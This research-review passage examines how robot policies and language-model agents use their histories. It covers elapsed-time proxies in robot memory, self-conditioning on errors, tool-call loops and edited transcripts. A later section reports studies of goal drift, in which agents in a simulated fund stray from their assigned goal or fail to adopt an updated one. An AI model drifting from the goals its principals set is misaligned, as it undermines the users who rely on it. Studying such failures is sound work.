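Agarwal and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies with different designs, history lengths and amounts of data. Past-action prediction had no clear benefit by itself. Freezing the encoder contributed to success, with or without past-action prediction, except in a task where the robot pushes a block to the centre and back. This is the opposite of the password result. A frozen encoder cannot overfit to long histories, which may matter more with the 24 to 160 demonstrations that are usual for their tasks than with the 600 in the password task.

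The network design that Torne and colleagues used did badly with long histories even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it. Agarwal and colleagues found that plain histories often worked with a different design and enough demonstrations. On a version of the marshmallow task, they worked with only 100 demonstrations, whereas Sobol Mark and colleagues had reached 25 per cent success with 250. However, the two studies used different robots, and Agarwal and colleagues' policy received 92 consecutive steps, while Sobol Mark and colleagues' policy received four past frames spaced three seconds apart. Agarwal and colleagues also trained each policy only once, so small differences between their policies' results mean little.

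In the block-pushing task, long-history policies trained on few demonstrations usually failed at the pushing. When they completed the task, they nearly always returned the block to the correct side, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that memory was not the problem. But that measure excludes unfinished runs, whose histories differ most from the expert's. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that policies lost track of the count in such unfamiliar histories.

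More demonstrations help in some of these studies, which fits the coverage explanation. In the mug task, the plain-history policy eventually caught up with Big Picture Policies, although performance fell at first as the data grew. But more demonstrations along the same narrow paths add little information about what to do off them. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, policies did worse with a history even though they trained on a constant supply of fresh simulated demonstrations. The marshmallow recordings included failed grasps followed by new attempts, yet the plain-history policy still did worse than one with no memory. Coverage explains this result less easily, though there may have been too few of these attempts to help.

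To separate the explanations, researchers could first sample a diffusion policy's next actions on the expert's recorded histories and measure how strongly they depend on past actions. If this dependence is weaker than the expert's, the policy underuses past actions even in familiar situations, and poor coverage of rollouts cannot be the reason. If the dependence weakens only in rollouts, poor coverage is the better explanation.

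One way to test the two explanations is to train the same policy on two datasets of equal size, keeping the encoder, chunk length and tasks the same. One dataset would contain clean demonstrations, and in the other the demonstrator would often miss on purpose and recover. The coverage explanation predicts that the second dataset would give a large advantage even without an auxiliary loss, while Torne and colleagues' explanation gives no reason to expect one. None of these studies includes this comparison.

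### Policies that come to need their history

A policy may also learn to rely on history its task does not require. In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 50 policies on 23 simulated kitchen tasks, with up to ten steps of history. A step is one cycle of observing, predicting a chunk of actions and carrying out part of it. When they cut the history to one step in testing, all 50 policies did worse.

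That alone could mean the tasks need memory, so they also trained policies of a single size with shorter histories from the start. For each history length, the table shows the average of two training runs, with policies tested at the length they were trained on.

| Steps of history | Error in predicting the expert's actions | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 47.2 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 47.7 |
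| 5 | 0.138 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 0.132 | 48.2 |

A policy trained with ten steps of history succeeded only about one percentage point more often than one trained with a single step. But when the ten-step policy received only one step, its success rate fell by 20 points, to 27.9 per cent. Unfamiliarity with short inputs does not obviously explain the drop, because the policy's training included histories of every length from one to ten steps. As in the driving studies, prediction error kept falling as the history grew, even after success had peaked, here at five steps.

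Agarwal and colleagues' remedy may reduce this dependence, although they did not test whether it does. They vary the length of the history during training, often starting with short histories and gradually lengthening them. With few demonstrations, the resulting long-history policies matched the best short-history ones.

Another task required history. A robot had to put three coloured blocks in order by a fixed sequence of swaps, and the current image does not determine the next swap. Yang and colleagues trained one policy with up to 608 steps of history, about two and a half minutes, and then tested it with different amounts. Success rose from 28 per cent with 32 steps to 95 per cent with all 608. When one swap was enough, the policy succeeded in all 24 runs at every history length. When five were needed, it succeeded in none of 16 runs with 32 steps and in 15 of 16 with 608.

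None of the demonstrations contained more than five swaps, but when Yang and colleagues let nine runs continue after the first success, one went on to 31 swaps in the correct sequence, over more than 14 minutes. The policy had therefore not simply memorised the length of the demonstrations, and seems to have learned the repeating cycle of swaps. But it had not learned to stop, and kept rearranging blocks that were already in the right order.

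## A robot memory that measures time instead of events

In the password task, elapsed time was one possible proxy for the number of buttons pressed. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested for this proxy in other robot policies by changing the elapsed time while keeping the events the same.

Their two main tasks come from *RoboMME*, a simulated benchmark of robot memory by Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026). In PickXtimes, an arm must pick up a cube and place it on a target one to five times, then press a button. In SwingXtimes, it must carry a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times, then press a button. As with the sugar, the scene looks much the same before every repetition, so pressing the button at the right time requires memory.

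The policy they studied most closely was the strongest one released with the benchmark. Its memory holds 32 frames, spaced evenly between the start of the run and the present, and each frame carries a time stamp that encodes its step number. The spacing widens as the run goes on, reaching one frame every ten steps after 310 steps, or 15.5 seconds. The robot memory in *MemoryVLA++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attaches a time step to every entry it stores.

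### Pauses that change nothing

Zhang and An call an event null if it takes up time but changes nothing the task depends on. They used three kinds: a pause, a wrist movement that rolls the gripper back and forth, and an empty grasp, in which the arm reaches down, closes its gripper on air and returns. Most runs contained two null events of the same kind. A memory that worked as a state would not change in response to them, because the right next action is the same with or without them.

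Each event had two versions. In the visible version, its frames enter the memory and the time stamps keep advancing. In the hidden version, the robot goes through the same pause or movement, but the program stores none of the frames and stops the time stamps until the event ends. The table gives successes in 50 runs.

| Event | PickXtimes, visible | PickXtimes, hidden | SwingXtimes, visible | SwingXtimes, hidden |
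|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | – | 44 | – |
| Two 5-second pauses | 16 | 45 | 10 | 47 |
| Two 15-second pauses | 16 | 44 | 12 | 46 |
| Two 5-second wrist movements | 16 | 46 | 10 | 45 |
| Two empty grasps | – | – | 23 | 47 |
| Short stops at random times | 20 | 46 | 17 | 45 |

After the 5-second pauses, all 34 failures in PickXtimes and 36 of the 40 in SwingXtimes were early stops, in which the policy pressed the button before finishing its repetitions. Zhang and An call this phantom progress. In PickXtimes, every run that required one repetition succeeded, and every run that required two or more failed.

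The hidden version rules out a physical explanation, because a hidden pause could have left the arm in an awkward pose or nudged the cube just as a visible one could. A pause also doesn't simply trigger the button press. A single pause at step 300 did no harm in runs of one or two repetitions, which were nearly over by then, but 23 of the 24 longer runs failed.

Hiding a pause removes both its frames and its effect on the time stamps, so either could have caused the policy's failure. The demonstrations also contained almost no pauses, so the policy might have failed simply because its history was unfamiliar.

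### Elapsed time as a proxy

Dai and colleagues generated their demonstrations by replaying scripted movements, so the pace is steady. Zhang and An measured how well the count can be predicted from the step number alone. Their predictor guessed the count that was most common at that step in other demonstrations. It was right 89 per cent of the time in PickXtimes and 80 per cent in SwingXtimes, compared with 47 and 42 per cent for always guessing the most common count.

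Like scripted data, some recordings of people operating real arms have this regularity. In two sets limited to demonstrations with three repetitions, the same predictor was right 92 and 93 per cent of the time. It was right only 62 and 75 per cent of the time on broader collections with a less regular pace. The proxy is therefore available in real recordings, but these results don't show that policies trained on those recordings use it.

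To test whether the policy used the time stamps, Zhang and An multiplied them by a constant, without adding null events or changing any frames. When the stamps ran 1.5 times too fast, successes in PickXtimes fell from 47 to 18, and all 32 failures were early stops. At half speed, successes fell to 24, and 23 of the 26 failures involved extra repetitions. Unfamiliar input could explain some failures, but not why the type of mistake reversed with the speed of the clock, and the half-speed stamps stayed within the range seen in training. The effect was weaker in SwingXtimes, where the fast clock reduced successes by only seven.

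The timing of the early stops also fits this explanation. In ordinary PickXtimes runs, the policy typically presses the button at step 279 after one repetition, and at steps 424, 579, 729 and 852 after two, three, four and five. Two 5-second pauses add 200 steps. In a run that requires three repetitions, the policy would then finish the second at about step 424 + 200 = 624. This is past the usual step 579, so it would press the button one repetition too soon. The same calculation gives an early press for every required number from two to five and none for one, which matches the runs that failed.

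A policy that counted the two pauses together as one extra repetition would fail in the same runs. Longer pauses can distinguish the two explanations. Two 15-second pauses add 600 steps, so the clock reads 879 after the first repetition, which is later than the usual press for any required number of repetitions. A policy that relies on the clock should press then, even if the task requires five repetitions, while one that counts the pauses as a repetition should press one repetition too early.

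Zhang and An ran this test on a policy of the same design that they had trained themselves. In runs that required at least three repetitions, 34 of 36 early presses came after at most one repetition. The measure they had originally planned to use gave a mixed result, so they repeated the test on new episodes with this criterion fixed beforehand. All 29 presses in the repeat came after one repetition.

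Zhang and An found a similar proxy in a second benchmark, though the evidence is weaker. A light blinks up to five times, and the robot must press a button the same number of times. More blinks take longer, so the robot can infer the number of blinks from the length of the signal. When every signal lasted 50 steps, the robot succeeded in only 6 of 50 runs, down from 24. Five of those six runs had five blinks, which normally take about 50 steps. But 24 of 50 was already below the standard of competence that Zhang and An had set for interpreting the results.

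### Removing the time stamps

Removing the time stamps solves only part of the problem. Zhang and An trained a policy that differed from their stamped policy only in having no time stamps. It counted about as well, and rescaling the stamps did not affect it. But two 5-second pauses cut its success from 42 to 21 in PickXtimes and from 47 to 14 in SwingXtimes, and hiding the pauses restored it to 44 and 46.

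The reason is that idle frames still take up room in a memory that samples evenly in time. After 450 steps of work and 200 of pausing, about 32 × 200/650 ≈ 10 of the 32 frames show the robot standing still. Zhang and An tested what it was about these frames that did the damage:

- Replacing them all with one earlier still frame made little difference (17 and 13 successes), so it hardly matters which moment they show.
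- Filling their places with repeats of frames from the robot's work, with no pause, did little harm (38 and 48), so the loss of some working frames is not the cause.
- Inserting identical frames into the memory, again with no pause, did more harm the more there were. In PickXtimes, two such frames left 45 successes, six left 37 and twelve left 24.

The memory also still contained the timing information without the stamps, since a simple linear model could estimate the elapsed time quite accurately from its contents. That does not prove that the policy uses this information, and Zhang and An leave open which feature of the idle frames the policy responds to.

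Idle frames can also lower success when the robot isn't relying on a proxy. In RouteStick, another task in the benchmark, the robot watches a video of a route around some sticks and must then reproduce the route. Frames from the video and from the robot's own run share the 32 places in memory. Two 15-second pauses cut success from 33 of 50 runs to 7, because the idle frames pushed out video frames that the robot needed. When the program reserved the video's usual places, success returned to 32, even though the time stamps still advanced. A drop in success after a pause is therefore not enough to show that the robot relies on elapsed time.

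### Memories filled in other ways

Zhang and An tested the same events on policies that fill their memories differently. One keeps the parts of frames whose pixels have changed. Two others add an entry only when the robot reaches a new sub-goal, such as the second pick, and store it as either a picture or text. LTM-π, an independent system, adds an entry at every step describing the change from the previous frame. The pauses lasted 15 seconds in the first four rows and 5 seconds in the last, and the wrist movements lasted 5 seconds in every row.

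| What fills the memory | PickXtimes: no event | Pauses | Wrist movements | SwingXtimes: no event | Pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames evenly spaced in time | 47 | 16 | 16 | 44 | 12 |
| Changed pixels | 39 | 30 | 21 | 45 | 27 |
| Pictures at sub-goals | 38 | 39 | 38 | 24 | 23 |
| Text at sub-goals | 46 | 48 | 47 | 1 | 2 |
| One entry per step (LTM-π) | 50 | 7 | 15 | 50 | 9 |

The first four rows support the idea that a policy is vulnerable to whatever its memory records. A still robot changes few pixels and a moving wrist changes many, so in PickXtimes the wrist movements hurt the pixel-based memory more than the pauses did. The sub-goal memories were unaffected in that task, but both counted poorly in SwingXtimes. Empty grasps that ended away from the starting pose also lowered the picture memory's PickXtimes score from 38 to 27, much as empty drops of marshmallows had misled the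 keyframe detector.

With pauses, LTM-π lost 43 of its 50 successes in PickXtimes. Its entries describe motion, so Zhang and An had predicted that pauses would hardly affect it. But each idle step still added an entry, and the policy apparently treated the extra entries as progress, although they recorded almost no movement.

### Removing an event instead of adding time

A different kind of test removes an event from the history. In *SimpleMemVLA*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) give their policy up to 60 seconds of video at two frames a second, with timestamps written as text. Before each movement, the policy writes a sentence describing its current step. It succeeded in every PickXtimes run and in 96 per cent of SwingXtimes runs.

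Yin and colleagues greyed out the frames of one completed pick-and-place. The policy's count fell by exactly one, for example from the fourth pick to the third, and the arm made one pick too many. Greying out a comparable stretch of history without a pick left the count unchanged. Greying out frames does not change how much time the history covers, so a policy that relied only on elapsed time would have kept its count. This policy evidently uses the frames that show the picks.

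However, a policy can be sensitive to both events and elapsed time. Masking cannot rule this out, because it removes an event without adding time in which nothing happens. Zhang and An tested for this by running the released SimpleMemVLA policy with null events. In PickXtimes, two 5-second pauses lowered its success only from 50 to 47, but wrist movements lowered it to 38. In SwingXtimes, it succeeded 36 times with pauses and 33 times with wrist movements, compared with 48 and 49 when the program hid the same events. Most failures after wrist movements were again early stops. SimpleMemVLA is much more robust than the 32-frame policy, but its count does not depend on completed events alone.

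The policy's use of time seems to vary with the task. When Yin and colleagues set all the written times to zero, the policy could still recall where it had covered a block, but it became much worse at counting button presses. In PickXtimes, Zhang and An found that rescaling the written times had little effect. Stretching the video to 1.5 times its length caused six early stops, all in runs that required five repetitions.

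### Training with pauses or indexing by events

The coverage explanation from the robot-arm studies suggests adding pauses to the training data as a simple remedy. Zhang and An inserted still frames into the remembered history during training and let the time stamps advance over them. A strong version added about 270 steps of pausing to the average training example, and a weaker one about 22.

Their other remedy was an event index, which advances the memory by events instead of time and needs no retraining. A program compares each new frame with those already kept to find stretches in which nothing happened. In these stretches, the arm returns to an earlier position, the scene around it looks the same as before, and the gripper has not grasped, released, lifted or set down anything in between. The program reduces each such stretch to a single frame and drops all but the first few frames of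 a long standstill. It then renumbers the time stamps to count only the frames kept.

The table compares the two remedies, again in successes out of 50. Zhang and An trained the first three policies on one machine and the policy in the last two rows on another.

| Policy | PickXtimes: no event | 5-second pauses | SwingXtimes: no event | 5-second pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added pauses | 32 | 16 | 46 | 11 |
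| Strong pause training | 24 | 25 | 19 | 10 |
| Weaker pause training | 39 | 19 | 48 | 12 |
| Stamped policy, no remedy | 41 | 17 | 48 | 10 |
| Same policy with event index | 36 | 34 | 48 | 30 |

Strong pause training stopped pauses from affecting the policy in PickXtimes, but mainly by damaging its ability to count. On a separate set of 50 PickXtimes runs without null events, it succeeded in 17, compared with 45 for the policy trained without added pauses. Weaker pause training preserved counting in SwingXtimes but gave almost no protection against pauses. These results are evidence against a simple version of the coverage explanation, because adding pauses to training did not teach the policy to ignore them while still counting. The evidence is limited because Zhang and An tried only two strengths and trained one policy at each.

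Scores also varied between runs, which makes the smaller gaps hard to interpret. Four policies trained with the same recipe and random seed scored between 32 and 44 in PickXtimes without null events, and two evaluations of another condition differed by eight successes. Scores with visible pauses varied much less. Zhang and An tested three of the four policies this way in PickXtimes, and each scored 16 or 17. Hiding the pauses did not always restore a policy's score completely. The stamped policy in the table reached only 38 in SwingXtimes with its pauses hidden, compared with 48 without any, and Zhang and An could not explain the gap.

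The event index recovered 17 of the 24 successes that this policy had lost to pauses in PickXtimes and 20 of the 38 in SwingXtimes. It also recovered 17 of 25 lost to wrist movements and 30 of 35 lost to empty grasps. A simpler program that only dropped still frames worked at least as well against pauses in PickXtimes, but did not help with wrist movements. Removing null events from memory is therefore enough to prevent much of the damage. It is still unclear whether a robot could detect such events reliably, because the rule closely matches the way Zhang and An constructed them and uses noise-free signals from the simulator.

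The rule can also discard real progress. In PickXtimes, the arm releases the cube and later comes back down to it, which may look like a return to an earlier situation. On new episodes without null events, adding the event index reduced the successes of the benchmark's own policy from 139 to 120 out of 150, partly because the policy sometimes made an extra repetition. The index did not reduce overall success on the other 15 tasks. The coffee robot would be a hard case because adding a real spoonful of sugar also leaves the arm and the picture as they were. The program would have to detect the sugar leaving the spoon.

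Short stops at random times are probably the most realistic null events, because a safety system or a slow planner could cause them. The event index helped only a little with these stops, raising success from 20 to 27 in PickXtimes and from 17 to 24 in SwingXtimes. Many of the stops were too brief for the rule to remove, and together their frames still filled much of the memory.

Tests on a physical robot give some support for choosing frames by event. In *KEMO*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a two-armed robot cover three blocks and uncover them in reverse order. With evenly spaced frames, it never completed the task in 12 attempts. They attribute this partly to retries, which lengthened the run and changed which frames the memory kept. With frames chosen at moments when the arm slowed down and the scene had changed, the robot succeeded three times, and nine times when training also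 gave more weight to those moments. The difference between three successes and none could easily be chance, and Zeng and colleagues did not insert pauses.

In some tasks, elapsed time is part of the state, and a memory that omits it will fail. Zhang and An trained a policy to move an object while a timer light was within a set range, which it did in all 50 runs. When its memory included a 50-step pause, it still succeeded in 35 runs. When they hid the pause from its memory, it acted too late every time.

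## Language-model agents that follow their own transcripts

A robot has to infer its past actions from frames or time stamps, but a language-model agent can read its own in the transcript, where every earlier answer and command appears in the same form as the next one it has to write. Language models are first trained to predict how existing text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. An agent's past errors can therefore lead to new ones, even when they are irrelevant to the next step.

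### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + D[kₜ],

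where kₜ is the word and D[kₜ] its number. If the total is 40 and the new word stands for −15, the answer is 25.

The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady 1 per cent chance of error on each turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

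Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The decline could have come from the length of the transcript or from the errors in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

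When all the earlier answers were correct, larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Increasing model size therefore largely solved the problem of length alone. But accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, and this effect did not shrink in larger models.

Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering were equally accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its steps did not make it similarly resistant to earlier errors. Reinforcement learning may have helped by rewarding correct answers instead of likely continuations. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent of the last. The experiment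 does not separate these explanations.

For a model without such training, Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only a short window of recent turns helped, and the model lasted longer as the window shrank. This works because the task is Markovian given the model's latest total. That total and the new word determine the right answer, so a short window keeps everything the model needs and drops most of the old errors. In the sugar task, a short window could drop the first spoonful, which the agent still needs to know about.

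They also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that about 20 per cent of failures resembled self-conditioning in GAIA, which tests general assistants, compared with 33 per cent in the shopping tasks of WebShop and 48 per cent in the household tasks of ALFWorld. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the results from injecting errors, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when the task is too hard for it.

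### Loops and lost records

Agents that use tools sometimes repeat an action exactly. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call with the same arguments and result as an earlier call. In one example, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches three times for an unvisited server and gets the same location each time because it has not marked that server as visited.

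Their main benchmark, CodeGym, turns programming problems into tasks for tool-using agents. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of tasks when it had its full history. It looped in 57.3 per cent when the program replaced older parts of the transcript with a summary each time the history exceeded 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words).

Chen and colleagues tested how the record of an agent's latest call affects its next action. They took 300 transcripts from points after a summary and sampled the next action with and without that record. The agent repeated the call in 3.3 per cent of samples when the record was present and in 48.8 per cent when it was missing. This suggests that loops do not come only from copying what is in the transcript, since removing old calls should then have reduced them.

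The loops in full runs fit this result. With summaries, 25.2 per cent of runs repeated a call that the transcript still contained verbatim, which is close to the rate with full history. Another 32.1 per cent repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. Lost records therefore account for the increase in loops over full history, but not for the loops that occur while the record is still in the transcript. Several kinds of summary that kept an explicit record of past actions still led to loops in 52.0 to 62.7 per cent of runs.

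A summary that omits a call can make two histories look identical, one in which the agent has made the call and one in which it hasn't. Suppose every call the agent makes after the first summary has a probability of at least δ of being a repeat. If the agent averages at most ε repeats per task, it can average at most ε/δ calls after that summary. With δ = ¼ and ε = ½, the limit is an average of two calls. An agent that can't tell new calls from repeats can therefore avoid loops only by making fewer calls.

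DeLoop turns the agent's own loops into training data. Each pair consists of the looping call and the first different, non-looping action the agent took later in the same run. Training makes the later action more likely than the looping call at the point where the loop occurred. In the grid example, training favors marking the server over searching again. DeLoop does not require information about whether the agent solved the task.

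After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1 per cent of tasks, still with summaries. The average run shortened from 15.0 steps to 4.7, but task success barely changed, from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. This is partly because the trained agent gave up its search sooner. At 250 points where the untrained agent had looped, the trained one submitted a final answer 24.0 per cent of the time, up from 3.6 per cent before training. It chose the recorded way out of the loop about as often as before. Shorter runs explain only part of the drop in looping, since loops also fell as a share of all actions, from 24.8 to 2.3 per cent. The same method raised task success by about seven percentage points in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.

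### Repeating a call that has just failed

Keeping a record can also make repetition more likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In a simulated office, they called tools for contacts, files and calendars, and three of them also repaired short Python programs. Gumaan measured whether a failed call became less likely once the transcript contained the call and its error message:

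G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o).

Here C is the transcript before the attempt, a is the failed call, o is the error message, and π gives the model's probability of writing a. A positive G means the record of the failure made the model less likely to repeat the call. If the probability instead doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, G would be −0.69.

The average G was negative for every model in both settings. In the office tasks, the failed call's average share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. If the models had always written the most likely next token, they would have produced that exact call in 19 per cent of cases after the attempt and in none before it. The rate after the attempt ranged from zero in two models to 43 per cent in the smallest.

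Gumaan tested whether the models were misreading the errors by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The presence of the call itself accounted for 83 per cent of the effect. The error message added little, and in program repair it slightly discouraged repetition. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect.

These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that the record of a call prevented repeats. The two studies used different kinds of calls, which probably explains much of the difference. Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones, so the models were unlikely to write them before they appeared in the transcript. In DeLoop, the agent had already chosen the call once and was likely to choose it again if it lost the record.

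Gumaan's test of a model acting on its own supports this explanation. With the ordinary transcript, 31 per cent of the failed actions by Qwen2.5-0.5B were exact repeats of earlier failures. When the program deleted each failed attempt from the transcript, the figure rose to 80 per cent. The model always wrote the most likely next token, so it made the same mistake again when given the same transcript. Blocking the failed strings reduced repeats to 8 per cent, but the model did not solve more tasks. The test used one very small model on 24 tasks, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents.

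### Goals taken from the transcript

An agent may also infer its goal from its transcript. Goal drift is an agent's departure from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent was instructed to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a set value. It then had to notice that the fund had reached that value and return to minimising emissions.

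One score measures the drop, compared with a baseline run, in the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. A separate score measures the agent's failure to sell stocks left over from the profit phase. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted more after longer profit phases, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly.

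A longer phase puts more text between the instructions and the current decision, but it also contains more examples of the agent buying for profit. To test the effect of length, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with a single message that repeated one token until it was equally long. Drift was much lower than in the original runs, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old stocks. In another version, they kept the user messages but replaced each of the agent's replies with a meaningless sentence. Drift then rose with the number of these sentences, which suggests that agents continue patterns in the transcript.

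However, the meaningless sentences contained no examples of profit-seeking. An agent that imitated them would stop using its tools, which would raise its drift score. Models that had drifted more in the original experiment tended to score higher here too, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the same simulation. The goal was now profit, and stakeholders sent messages pressing the agent to consider the environment. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from the goal, while the newer models kept to it apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs for ten more steps.

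Qwen3-235B generally continued to drift, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, where GPT-4o-mini's run included a 32-step phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

A model that takes over a run inherits the portfolio as well as the transcript. In the harder version, most models invested new money for profit but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget, including the money in existing holdings. But such an agent has failed to undo the effects of earlier decisions, which is different from adopting the wrong goal.

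Another test gives clearer evidence that agents follow their own transcripts. After each model had pursued profit for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in its original instructions to reducing emissions, without sending a new message. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually did, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

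Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini in this setting returned to the assigned goal. The task may have been easier because the agent only had to sort a queue, but Menon and colleagues did not test this.

### Editing the record and the world separately

The portfolio in the takeover experiments shows how a mistake can outlast the transcript in which it occurred. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They saved an agent's transcript together with the exact state of its simulated world, so that they could edit either one and let a model continue from there.

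In their main benchmark, AgentCE-Bench, an agent fills hidden slots in a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan. They used 319 situations from two-thirds of the way through a task, after an agent had entered a wrong value and the environment had accepted it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from four versions of the transcript, with the same wrong value in the grid every time. Recovery is the share of the next few unfinished slots, usually three, that were correct at the end.

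| Version of the transcript | Recovery (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error | 50.1 |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 50.6 |
| Original plus a truthful note about the error and the correct value | 65.8 |
| Error rewritten as a successful entry of the correct value | 43.7 |

The rewritten transcript contained the right answer, but the agents did worse than when they could see the error. If they had merely copied values from the transcript, the rewriting should have helped. They may instead have treated the transcript as a list of finished work and left the slot alone because it looked correct. That explanation is incomplete, because about two-thirds of the loss was in other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

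The gain from the truthful note is not strong evidence for keeping errors visible, because most of it was in the slot the note mentioned, and the note supplied the answer. In a separate set of runs, a note that identified the error without correcting it had no clear effect. The correct value alone raised recovery by 11.7 percentage points over the original transcript, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A program that manages an agent's history will often not know the correct value, so the six-point loss from the rewriting is more relevant to such a program.

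The other benchmark, AppWorld, has agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped each run just after the agent had changed a database, for instance by saving a draft email. They then varied the database and the receipt (the environment's reply to the action) independently. The database either contained the change or did not, and the agent saw either the original confirmation or an error message stating that no data had changed. The table gives the number of runs, out of 260 in each condition, in which GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task.

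| Receipt | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 74 (28 per cent) | 127 (49 per cent) |
| Failure | 118 (45 per cent) | 100 (38 per cent) |

A success receipt lowered task success by 17 percentage points when the change was missing from the database and raised it by 10 when the change was present, a difference of 27 points. Of the eight models tested, six showed a positive difference at the 97.5 per cent confidence level and a seventh did at the 95 per cent level, while GPT-4o mini did at neither.

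The agents used other evidence besides the receipt. After a success receipt, they repeated the request in 53 per cent of runs if the change was missing and in 10 per cent if it was present. In tasks where the original action had added a record to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical one in 51 per cent of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4 per cent after a true success receipt. Reasoning did not fully protect against false receipts, which still lowered the success of GPT-5.5, a model that used reasoning in this experiment.

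### Why a clean history can mislead

Correcting the history helped in the running-sum task because the total existed only in the transcript. A meal plan or a database exists outside it, so editing the transcript removes the evidence of a mistake without fixing it. The agent then can't tell from the transcript whether the mistake has been fixed, which may affect what it should do next. For example, if a program changed one of the coffee robot's misses into a successful scoop, the log would show two spoonfuls while the cup contained one.

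Repairing the world along with the transcript does not clearly solve the problem for every model. Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the rewriting test on the same 319 situations, with and without the error in the grid. Rewriting lowered recovery by 5.5 percentage points when the error remained and by an average of 1.6 points when it was repaired, a drop that could be chance. But GPT-5.5's recovery still fell by 5.5 points in the repaired grid, while Claude Sonnet 5's showed no clear drop. The effect of rewriting differed by only 3.9 points between the two grids, and the interval for that difference, from 0.6 to 7.2, included values below the 3-point margin they had set in advance. The link between the transcript's effect and the state of the world is therefore much better established in AppWorld than in the grid.

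The most serious limit that Pakhomov and colleagues name is that the note was truthful and came as a user message, while the rewritten action was false and appeared as the agent's own. Older models notice errors more readily in a user's message than in their own output, so the source may explain part of the gap. Testing a false note and a truthful edit to the agent's own action would separate the effects of source and truth. The AppWorld receipts also differed in more than truth. Only the failure receipt stated that no data had changed, which may have encouraged the duplicate records.

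In AgentCE-Bench, 71 per cent of runs used all 24 permitted steps, and the share was highest with the rewritten transcript. This is unlikely to have created the gap, because the gap was already larger after six steps, when nearly all the runs were still going. The four-version test covered only two models, and both continued transcripts that other models had produced. Two planned analyses never ran in their registered form, so Pakhomov and colleagues used reimplementations. They also did not complete one control experiment.

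They also wrote the edits and chose the situations themselves, and did not test a real program that summarises or repairs histories, so the results do not show how often such programs do harm. Transcripts also fail to match the state of the environment when nobody has edited them. In 393 of 1,074 AgentCE-Bench runs that the agent had declared finished, the grid contained a wrong value that the environment had confirmed as set.

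### How far the comparison with imitation goes

Self-conditioning is the closest match to the failures of cloned policies. A language model's early training is a form of behavioural cloning, with the text's writers as the experts. Like the sequence predictor that Ross and colleagues described, the model learns from words that other people chose but has to continue from its own when it is used. Sinha and colleagues note that this problem is called exposure bias at the level of single words, and they mention an early proposal to treat it with reinforcement learning. Self-conditioning is also close to self-delusion, because the model treats its own wrong answers as evidence of how the text should continue.

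Like DAgger, DeLoop trains on histories that the agent's own policy produced. But it takes the better action from later in the same run instead of from an expert, and that action may itself be poor. This may be one reason the 8-billion-parameter model learned to stop looping without solving many more tasks.

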